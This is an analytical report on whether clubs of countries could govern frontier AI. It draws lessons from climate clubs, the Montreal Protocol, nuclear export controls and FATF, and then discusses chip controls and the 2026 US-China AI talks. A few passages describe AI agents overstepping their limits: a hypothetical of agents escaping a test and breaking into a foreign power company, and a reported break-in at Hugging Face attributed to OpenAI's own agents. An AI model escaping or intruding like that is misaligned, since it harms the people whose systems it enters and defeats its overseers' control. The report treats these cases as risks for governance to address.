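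The sums involved in the G7's Climate Club are small. At the UN climate conference in 2025, Carsten Schneider announced in *Keynote on the Climate Club* that Germany, Britain and a partner organisation planned to put 30 million euros into a fund for industrial projects. *Side payments*, a modelling study of climate clubs whose members pay others to join, estimates the payments at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The G7 club offers neither a penalty nor a reward on the scale required in the models, so its growth is not evidence that a demanding club can expand.

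### Europe's carbon border charge

The closest real test of Nordhaus's idea is the European Union's carbon border charge, which the EU introduced without forming a club. Since January 2026 the charge has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the emissions from making these goods at roughly the price that European producers pay, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Unger classes the charge as domestic policy because foreign governments do not join it.

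The deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon. If Türkiye does so, it keeps some of the money that Europe would otherwise collect on a Turkish steelmaker's emissions. Türkiye passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Britain plans a border charge similar to Europe's from 2027.

The European charge probably hastened some of these decisions, but it did not cause all of them. China had planned to expand its carbon market for years, and Britain already had a carbon price. China's price is still far below Europe's, so Chinese exporters can expect to pay most of the difference at the border.

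Border taxes are expected to have little effect on emissions. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even the best-designed ones would cut global emissions by a further 1.3 per cent, closing 3.4 per cent of the gap that free riding creates. Such taxes don't cover anything a country makes for its own use. They also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes the fuels cheaper for countries that don't tax them. And if customs officers charge every firm according to its national industry's average emissions, no firm gains by becoming cleaner. Europe partly avoids this last problem by letting importers report a factory's actual emissions.

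Farrokhi and Lashkaripour compare border charges and clubs in the same model and find that a club achieves much better results. A club threatens all of a country's trade unless its government changes policy, while a border charge taxes only certain goods. Exporters can also respond to the charge by selling their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, which leaves total emissions unchanged.

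Even this limited charge has caused much resentment. India has called it unfair to developing countries, and Russia brought a complaint against it at the WTO in 2025. The United States pressed for concessions, and the European Commission promised more flexibility that August. Unger points out that poorer countries have less capacity to comply with its rules. A small exporter may run a fairly clean factory but be unable to pay someone to measure and verify its emissions.

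The European Union is phasing the charge in until 2034, so it will not have its full effect for years. So far, it shows that a large market can get other governments to adjust their policies without their consent, but not that they will adopt equally strict ones.

### Ozone, nuclear exports and money laundering

Outside climate policy, governments have used stronger levers and kept them for decades.

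| | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1987, with 24 countries and the European Community | 1975, with seven nuclear exporters | 1989, with 16 members chosen around the G7 |
| Now | 198 parties, effectively universal | 48 governments | About 40 members; more than 200 countries and territories committed to its standards |
| Lever | Ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties | Refusal to sell nuclear technology without inspections | Public lists of countries with weak controls, which banks treat as risky |
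| Help for weaker states | A fund that pays the extra cost of switching chemicals | Little | Training and advice, mostly through regional bodies |
| Main cost | Smuggling; money for the fund | Secret purchasing networks; resentment among buyers | Lost banking services; laws that exist mainly on paper |

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the most successful of the three and the least like a club. Any country could join from the start, but the 24 that signed in 1987 included most of the large producers. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. An outsider could avoid both bans by showing that it already met the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended more on what a country did than on whether it had signed.

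The trade bans worked best on countries that depended on trade. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, partly to protect those exports. China and India were harder to persuade, because each could make CFCs for its own huge market. They objected that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. That both joined after the fund was agreed suggests that the threat of trade bans alone would not have been enough.

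Countries also had less reason to free ride than they do on climate change. In the 1980s, American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country made cuts. Manufacturers were developing substitutes too. In terms of the ten-state example, some of the founders would have gained from restraint even if they acted alone, so they needed a treaty mainly to bring in everyone else.

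Evasion continued, but other countries could detect it. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, when legal supplies became scarce and expensive. In 2018, scientists noticed that one banned chemical was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. The ozone layer is now recovering, although the hole over Antarctica will probably not close until the 2060s.

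The Nuclear Suppliers Group began much more narrowly. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany then met privately in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. These countries included Cold War rivals, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the United States and China could cooperate on AI. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and could gain by keeping them from others.

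The group does not bind its members by treaty, and it decides by consensus. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, members agreed to supply major nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted international inspections of all their nuclear activities. The rule exempted the five recognised nuclear powers. The group therefore adopted a much stricter rule after growing well beyond seven members, though it took the discovery in Iraq to prompt the change.

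Export controls forced some governments to buy weapons parts one at a time through front companies. This slowed some weapons programmes, but nobody knows by how much. The controls also pushed some countries to make the technology themselves. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, after the United States tightened its supply of nuclear fuel. In Pakistan, Abdul Qadeer Khan used centrifuge designs taken from a European company, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A club of this kind probably fails worst when someone outside it starts exporting the technology.

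Many developing countries see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that withholds peaceful nuclear technology that the non-proliferation treaty entitles them to. Some critics eventually joined. Argentina became a member in 1994, South Africa in 1995 and Brazil in 1996, after all three had given up military programmes or unsupervised nuclear work. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections, although India had nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The exemption weakened the claim that the rules applied equally to all, and Pakistan has asked for the same treatment ever since. India applied for membership in 2016, but China blocked consensus and India has not been admitted.

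The Financial Action Task Force had more leverage, because almost every country needs foreign banks. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as honest income. Within a year it had written 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone.

In 2000 the task force began publishing a list of uncooperative countries and territories. It named 15, including the Cayman Islands, Israel and Russia, and added eight more the following year. Foreign banks became warier of doing business with them, and the listed governments hurried to pass new laws. All 23 were off the list by October 2006. The task force now keeps separate lists for serious and less serious failures. IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being put on the milder list reduced the flow of foreign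 capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

No member of the task force appeared on the first list, and small countries, especially in the Caribbean, complained that rich ones were judging everybody except themselves. The task force has since listed members too, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. It also set up a network of regional bodies through which non-members assess one another. Non-members did not have an equal part in writing the original standards, but they gained some influence over how assessors apply them.

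The rules have also harmed people who have done nothing wrong. To avoid trouble, banks have closed the accounts of charities and of firms that send migrants' wages home, instead of checking each customer. There is also more evidence that the rules change laws than that they reduce crime. The task force reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many were still poor at using them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money. A government under pressure can pass a law quickly, but catching money launderers takes much longer and is harder for foreign assessors to check.

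### Public support and the wider treaty record

The resentment in these cases came mainly from governments, which may not share their citizens' views. Robert Gampfer's *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (2016) used surveys to examine public support for climate clubs as an alternative to the UN talks. Public support matters because a club that asks voters to pay more for fuel may not outlast the next election. But it is only part of legitimacy. A club could be popular in every member country while outsiders regarded it as a cartel, which is roughly how many governments see the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This wider question of legitimacy has had little attention, and Unger found that only about a tenth of the literature on climate clubs mentions justice or equity.

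In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) brought together 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically analysed the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime matters and security mostly did not. Of the design features negotiators can control, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve results in those weaker fields.

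This fits the three cases fairly well. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty with a trade penalty, and the Financial Action Task Force works through finance, though it isn't a treaty. However, enforcement may be less effective than it appears, because governments more readily accept penalties for breaking rules they already intend to follow. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties by subject and design, so their results do not show whether a small membership makes an agreement work better.

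No existing AI agreement has an enforcement mechanism against a government that ignores it. On this evidence, adding a penalty would probably change the agreements' effect more than adding or removing signatories would.

### When clubs succeeded

The clubs that changed outsiders' behaviour controlled something that outsiders needed and could not soon replace. Few governments can do without foreign banks. Nuclear technology was easier to replace, though it took Argentina and Pakistan years. Once Pakistan had its own supply, the group had lost most of its influence there. China and India had large enough home markets to resist the ban on trade in CFCs until the other parties offered to pay.

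Outsiders also needed an acceptable way to end the penalty. A country could get off the money-laundering list by passing and enforcing laws, and a state outside the Montreal Protocol could escape the trade ban by meeting the protocol's limits. India could satisfy the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule only by opening all its nuclear work to inspection, including its weapons programme. It never did, and the suppliers exempted it in 2008. For poorer countries, acceptable terms usually included money or technical help.

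Members needed to see whether others were complying. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without any government's permission. Assessors can read a banking law but cannot easily tell how much illicit money still gets through, so the task force did better at changing laws than at stopping crime.

The last condition was that restraint was fairly cheap compared with the penalty. The makers of CFCs found substitutes, and banks could pass the cost of checking customers on to them. In Nordhaus's model, nearly every region joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but hardly any did at $100. Testing AI systems externally before release would probably cost developers relatively little, while a long halt to training would cost them much more. None of these clubs persuaded a major power to accept a sacrifice of that kind.

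## Can an AI club affect countries and developers outside it?

Earlier clubs changed outsiders' behavior when they controlled something outsiders needed, such as access to foreign banks or nuclear technology. For an AI club, the obvious equivalent is advanced chips. How much the club needs influence over outsiders depends on the danger, because its members alone can greatly reduce some harms but hardly affect others.

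### When one careless developer is enough

If a harm comes in many separate incidents, such as AI agents breaking into other people's computers, a club of three careful developers out of four is worth having even if the fourth never joins. But a terrorist who wants to grow a pathogen can choose which model to ask, so safety depends on the weakest standard among developers whose models are capable enough to help.

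In the example of five imaginary states, suppose that only A to D can build such a model, and that a state outside the club still takes precautions worth 1. If A, B and C agree on an obligation of 6, the terrorist will turn to D's model, so everyone's protection is only 1. If D joins, the common obligation falls to 3, but protection rises to 3. Tailored obligations would not improve on this, because even if A, B and C stayed at 6, the terrorist would turn to D's model, where the obligation would be 3.

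E cannot build the model, so the club loses nothing by leaving it out, unless E rents data centres to someone who can. For this kind of danger, the club needs only the states able to build the dangerous system, but it needs all of them, which might mean two states now and a dozen later.

The club could also try to prevent D from building the model at all.

| What the club does about D | Protection against an engineered pandemic |
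|---|---|
| Leaves D alone | 1 |
| Admits D, with a common obligation of 3 | 3 |
| Prevents D from building the model | 6 |
| Tries to prevent it and fails | 1, or 0 if D drops its precautions to catch up |

Holding D back gives the best result if it works. If failure leaves D's precautions at 1, trying to hold D back gives a better average result than admitting D when the chance of success is above 40 per cent (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3). If failure makes D careless, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A government that especially fears the worst outcome would want better odds than these before excluding D.

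Losing control of an AI system is a different problem because it can happen by accident, without anyone seeking out the weakest developer. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of a disastrous accident over some period. The chance of at least one accident is 34 per cent. If three developers reduce their own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to 13 per cent. If the fourth does so too, it falls to 4 per cent. A club of the first three would therefore remove more than half the risk, even though a single accident at any developer would be enough for a disaster.

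That result assumes the fourth developer carries on as before. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that when only some countries hold back, careful developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. If the fourth developer hurried to take the lead and its own risk rose to 30 per cent, the total risk would be 32 per cent, almost as high as with no club.

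### Who controls the chips

A club that wants to hold outsiders back would be dealing with an unusually concentrated industry in AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared it with the trade in nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

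MIRI names some of the companies that control the supply of AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. A handful of governments could therefore cut off nearly any country from AI chips, and copying this industry would be much harder for an outsider than copying centrifuges was for Pakistan.

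Under Belfield's proposal, an international agency would certify countries that properly regulated their frontier developers, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, but customs officers can detect chips more easily than they can tell whether an AI model helped design a car.

Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owned it. Auditors would then check a random sample of chips, and future chips might have built-in monitoring features. Belfield describes one way to look for undeclared training runs without seeing what chips are computing. Auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with such a run.

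Belfield thinks these institutions could take decades to build. They would also matter much less if developers learned to train frontier models with little computing power, or to spread the work across many small sites. Since he wrote, the American government has moved away from his proposal. Its executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and rejected compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a Geneva security institute. The United States, which has the most influence over the chip trade, might now fail the test that Belfield wanted importers to pass.

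### A coalition without the whole world

MIRI wants governments to go further than certification and halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task. It expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Critics object that some country would refuse to stop. MIRI accepts that one incautious project could undo everyone else's restraint, but argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could prevent such a project without including every country.

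Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres, so that outsiders could not rent them secretly. They would stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, whose stock would wear out or become obsolete. They would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad, since a few specialists who emigrated could greatly speed up a foreign project. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

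The plan works in theory because of who belongs to the coalition. MIRI says that if the United States, China and their close allies were members, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI hardware. The argument is far weaker if China is outside, because China already has frontier developers and is trying to reproduce each stage of chipmaking. MIRI's reasoning is therefore a good argument against requiring 193 members, but it gives little support to Amodei's coalition of democracies.

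MIRI's example of the sanctions on North Korea is also less reassuring than intended. MIRI cites them to show how countries can respond when a government pursues a forbidden technology. The sanctions did great economic damage, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. The world has lived with that failure for two decades, but in MIRI's view it would not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

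*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site, so inspectors would have to find equipment that fits in a small room. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

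A coalition that asked only for safety tests could use the same leverage less forcefully, and outsiders would have less reason to resist. Belfield's scheme is closer to this. A certified country could still build frontier models, so it would give up much less by accepting the terms than by accepting a halt.

### How far behind the outsiders are

A club can wait for outsiders to join if they are years behind its members. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

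Trump thinks the American lead is longer. In September 2026 he said it was "at least a year", perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate calls for some caution, because he had just said that the United States would not slow down, and a large lead makes American policy look successful. The shorter estimate from Scher and colleagues also calls for caution, because a short lead strengthens their case that one country cannot pause alone.

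Six months would still be useful against some dangers. If the club's developers withheld a model that was very good at finding software flaws, companies could use the time to fix many of those flaws before an outsider had an equally good model. But six months is too short for most countries to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine against a new pathogen.

The lag matters even more when the outsider publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then download and run the model, and no government can recall the copies. A club could withhold a dangerous model throughout its territory, only for a foreign developer to release an equally dangerous one worldwide half a year later. Chip controls would do little to stop people from using it, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

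### Doubts about non-proliferation

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines whether AI can be handled like nuclear weapons. It describes an arrangement in which a few major powers keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else with access to its economic benefits. The paper calls this arrangement NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

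They think it would be easier to set up than most international controls. Export restrictions do not need the consent of the countries they hold back. Powerful states like these restrictions because they preserve those states' advantage, and tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside them.

Such an arrangement is harder to maintain. Excluded countries resent the economic cost, and the members' own companies want to sell to them. Governments also overlook violations by friendly countries. When the Cold War ended, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls. An AI club might face this problem sooner, because chips have many harmless commercial uses. The American cabinet was already divided in November 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China and Bessent was more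 hostile, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Partial denial can make the outsider more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state with less computing power, facing a serious threat, may skip safety work to keep up with better-equipped rivals. This is the outcome in which the club tries to hold D back and D's precautions fall to 0. The result is theoretical, and a very poor or isolated state might fail to build anything. But a large country with its own engineers, power stations and chip factories would probably get close enough to its rivals to take the risk.

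NPT+ also does nothing to stop members from racing one another. The incentive to race for nuclear weapons weakened once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack. Another warhead was then worth little, and they agreed to reduce their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not know whether AI will follow this pattern. If developers find a reliable way to make systems safe, members may have little reason to build riskier ones, and keeping the technology in a few hands could be enough. If each more powerful system remains both tempting and dangerous, having fewer competitors will probably only delay disaster.

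Members could address this by accepting limits themselves and letting others verify them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had accepted such limits on developing a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. The ban on biological weapons is not a clear exception, because its strongest members had nuclear weapons instead and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. This history gives strong reason to doubt that major powers would accept a halt to AI development. It is less relevant to an agreement to test whether models can help people misuse pathogens, because neither the United States nor China loses military power when a model refuses to help a terrorist.

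They conclude that it is too early to know whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a single international project would be most feasible.

### What the existing levers reward

The United States already uses access to models and chips to influence other countries. In June 2026, Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. A week later at Evian, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restriction by letting selected countries or companies use advanced American models. These partners would use the models to build better cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out 'trusted partners' scheme* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

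This is a club benefit in Nordhaus's sense. It could also make the partners safer, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software helps the bank fix them. But the reported plan required partners to have Washington's trust, which is a matter of foreign policy, and did not require them to test their own developers' models or adopt any safety rule.

The second lever is Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chip supplies and critical minerals. On 15 November, the United States signed its San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, rely less on a few suppliers and set up working groups on innovation, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were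 expected to sign a week later.

Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, were not among the original signatories, so the declaration by itself did not unite the governments that could shut an outsider out of chipmaking. The "security" in the declaration is mostly security of supply, and its reported aims do not include preventing biological attacks or loss of control over AI.

Pax Silica would not find it hard to add a safety condition. Six of its ten signatories also belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so they already have public bodies that test models. Pax Silica could ask each member to have its frontier models tested for biological and cyber risks before release, and could offer testers to members that have none. That would give India or Qatar a reason to adopt such testing in return for reliable supplies. Washington would probably not insist on the condition while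 testing remains voluntary in the United States.

The third lever is exclusion. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy, with a licence, is still the H200, a grade below the company's best.

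Bessent did give a safety reason for keeping China behind, saying the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. But he mentioned no test that a Chinese developer could pass to get better chips, so a careful developer is in the same position as a careless one. A country could get off the money-laundering list by changing its laws, but China cannot end these restrictions by making its AI safer.

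The controls may still reduce catastrophic risk by slowing some developers down, but they don't give those developers any reason to be careful. They also encourage China to replace American chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. KJZZ quotes Trump telling reporters, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". If he is right, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for safety each year that it waits.

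Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, partners will lose another possible benefit, and a government that wants computing power on its own soil may look to Chinese suppliers. All three levers currently reward alignment with Washington. The trusted partners scheme and Pax Silica could reward safety as well with little change. The chip controls could do so only if the United States were willing to sell better chips to a rival that behaved well.

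### The United States and China as a club of two

The United States and China, which together hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, do not need such leverage over each other if they can agree directly. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

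The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. China treated them largely as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The United States treated them as a discussion of national security and technology. Brookings, an American think tank, describes the result as a mismatch, with American technical specialists facing Chinese diplomats and political officials.

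Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. They announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel in September and met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments describe the results as follows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again by November | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again in November |
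| Incident channel (September) | Both sides agreed to set one up | Both sides agreed to set one up |
| Human control (November) | People must take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI must not launch major operations by itself | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
| Guardrails (November) | The two leaders will establish "joint guardrails" | Xi called for closer communication and coordination |

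The September texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely and differ mainly in what they call the technology. Neither defines "incident". In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

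The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing would have to judge quickly whether this was an attack. A call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response, but only if the American official knows what happened. In July 2026, after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI took four days to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. A hotline between governments therefore needs a rule requiring developers to report incidents to their own government quickly. New York's new law, which GCSP describes, allows about 72 hours, which is still a long time in a crisis between nuclear powers.

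The Shenzhen results are vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a television interview the next day, and that neither government put it in a written statement. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but names no limits on military systems. The site also asks what human involvement would mean. An officer might approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm every strike, which would restrain an army much more.

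If both governments meant what Bessent said, they have gone beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But most armies would probably say they already keep people involved in major operations, so the promise may change little. It is also marginal to the catastrophic-risk priorities, because it addresses loss of control over military systems but not a terrorist's pathogen or a company's escaped agents. Earlier in November, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would have been more relevant to those dangers, but when he described the results of the trip, he focused on the military understanding.

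At the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The statements are consistent if he objects to worldwide rules but accepts a private arrangement with the only other country he regards as a competitor. That would mean he prefers the smallest possible club, though he gave no details of what it would do.

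TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, dated 28 November, reported that neither the US nor China had explained how their understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

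### Rivals and friends

The GCSP article argues that rival major powers disagree about almost everything in AI except the worst outcomes. It lists four concerns that appear in the policies of very different governments: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It predicts that cooperation on these will last because each would be a catastrophe for all the powers at once.

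Friends have many projects in common, so their meetings fill up with other topics, as the G7's did with growth, energy and trade. A short agenda of shared dangers suits rivals, because they have fewer things they can safely discuss and neither wants to give the other a chance to press other issues. This is why the Soviet Union and the United States could both take part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group when they agreed on very little else.

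The American and Chinese militaries offer a smaller example. Their officers met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit to review how well both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that this was the second such working meeting of the year. The rules set out what a captain should do when a foreign ship comes too close, and officials can check his actions against them. They haven't ended the rivalry at sea and were never supposed to. The AI channel has no such rules yet.

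The evidence on AI itself is thinner than the GCSP article suggests. Governments can list the same dangers without agreeing to do anything about them, as the Bletchley Declaration showed. Chinese frameworks and bills in the US Congress may use similar words but require quite different things of a developer.

Talks between rivals are also easy to break off. The Geneva channel ended with a change of president, and the present one depends heavily on two leaders who say they get on well. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could stop it in a day. Allies, by contrast, can quarrel over trade while their testing institutes keep working together. China may again value the dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations, which would give its officials a reason to keep meeting but less reason to settle anything difficult.

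Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's belief that the US had a comfortable lead made him freer to approve talks. But Trump told reporters in September that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", meaning share its technology. He may be willing to discuss AI safety only as long as the US doesn't have to disclose anything, and checking compliance nearly always requires some disclosure.

Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. This is probably right where neither side has to give anything up, such as in agreeing what counts as an incident. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists looks like another such case, and in May Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol for it. The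 history that Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed also suggests that great powers find it easier to restrict others than themselves.

To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, however, governments would have to restrict what developers publish. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing has been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Brookings lists open-source models and chip export controls among the issues the dialogue still has to address, and the two may have to be settled together. An agreement would have depth if both governments stopped their developers from publishing the weights of any model that failed an agreed test for biological weapons. The United States would give up fairly little, because its leading companies mostly keep their weights private. China would lose part of what makes its models attractive abroad. It might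 reasonably ask for better chips in return, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older ones.
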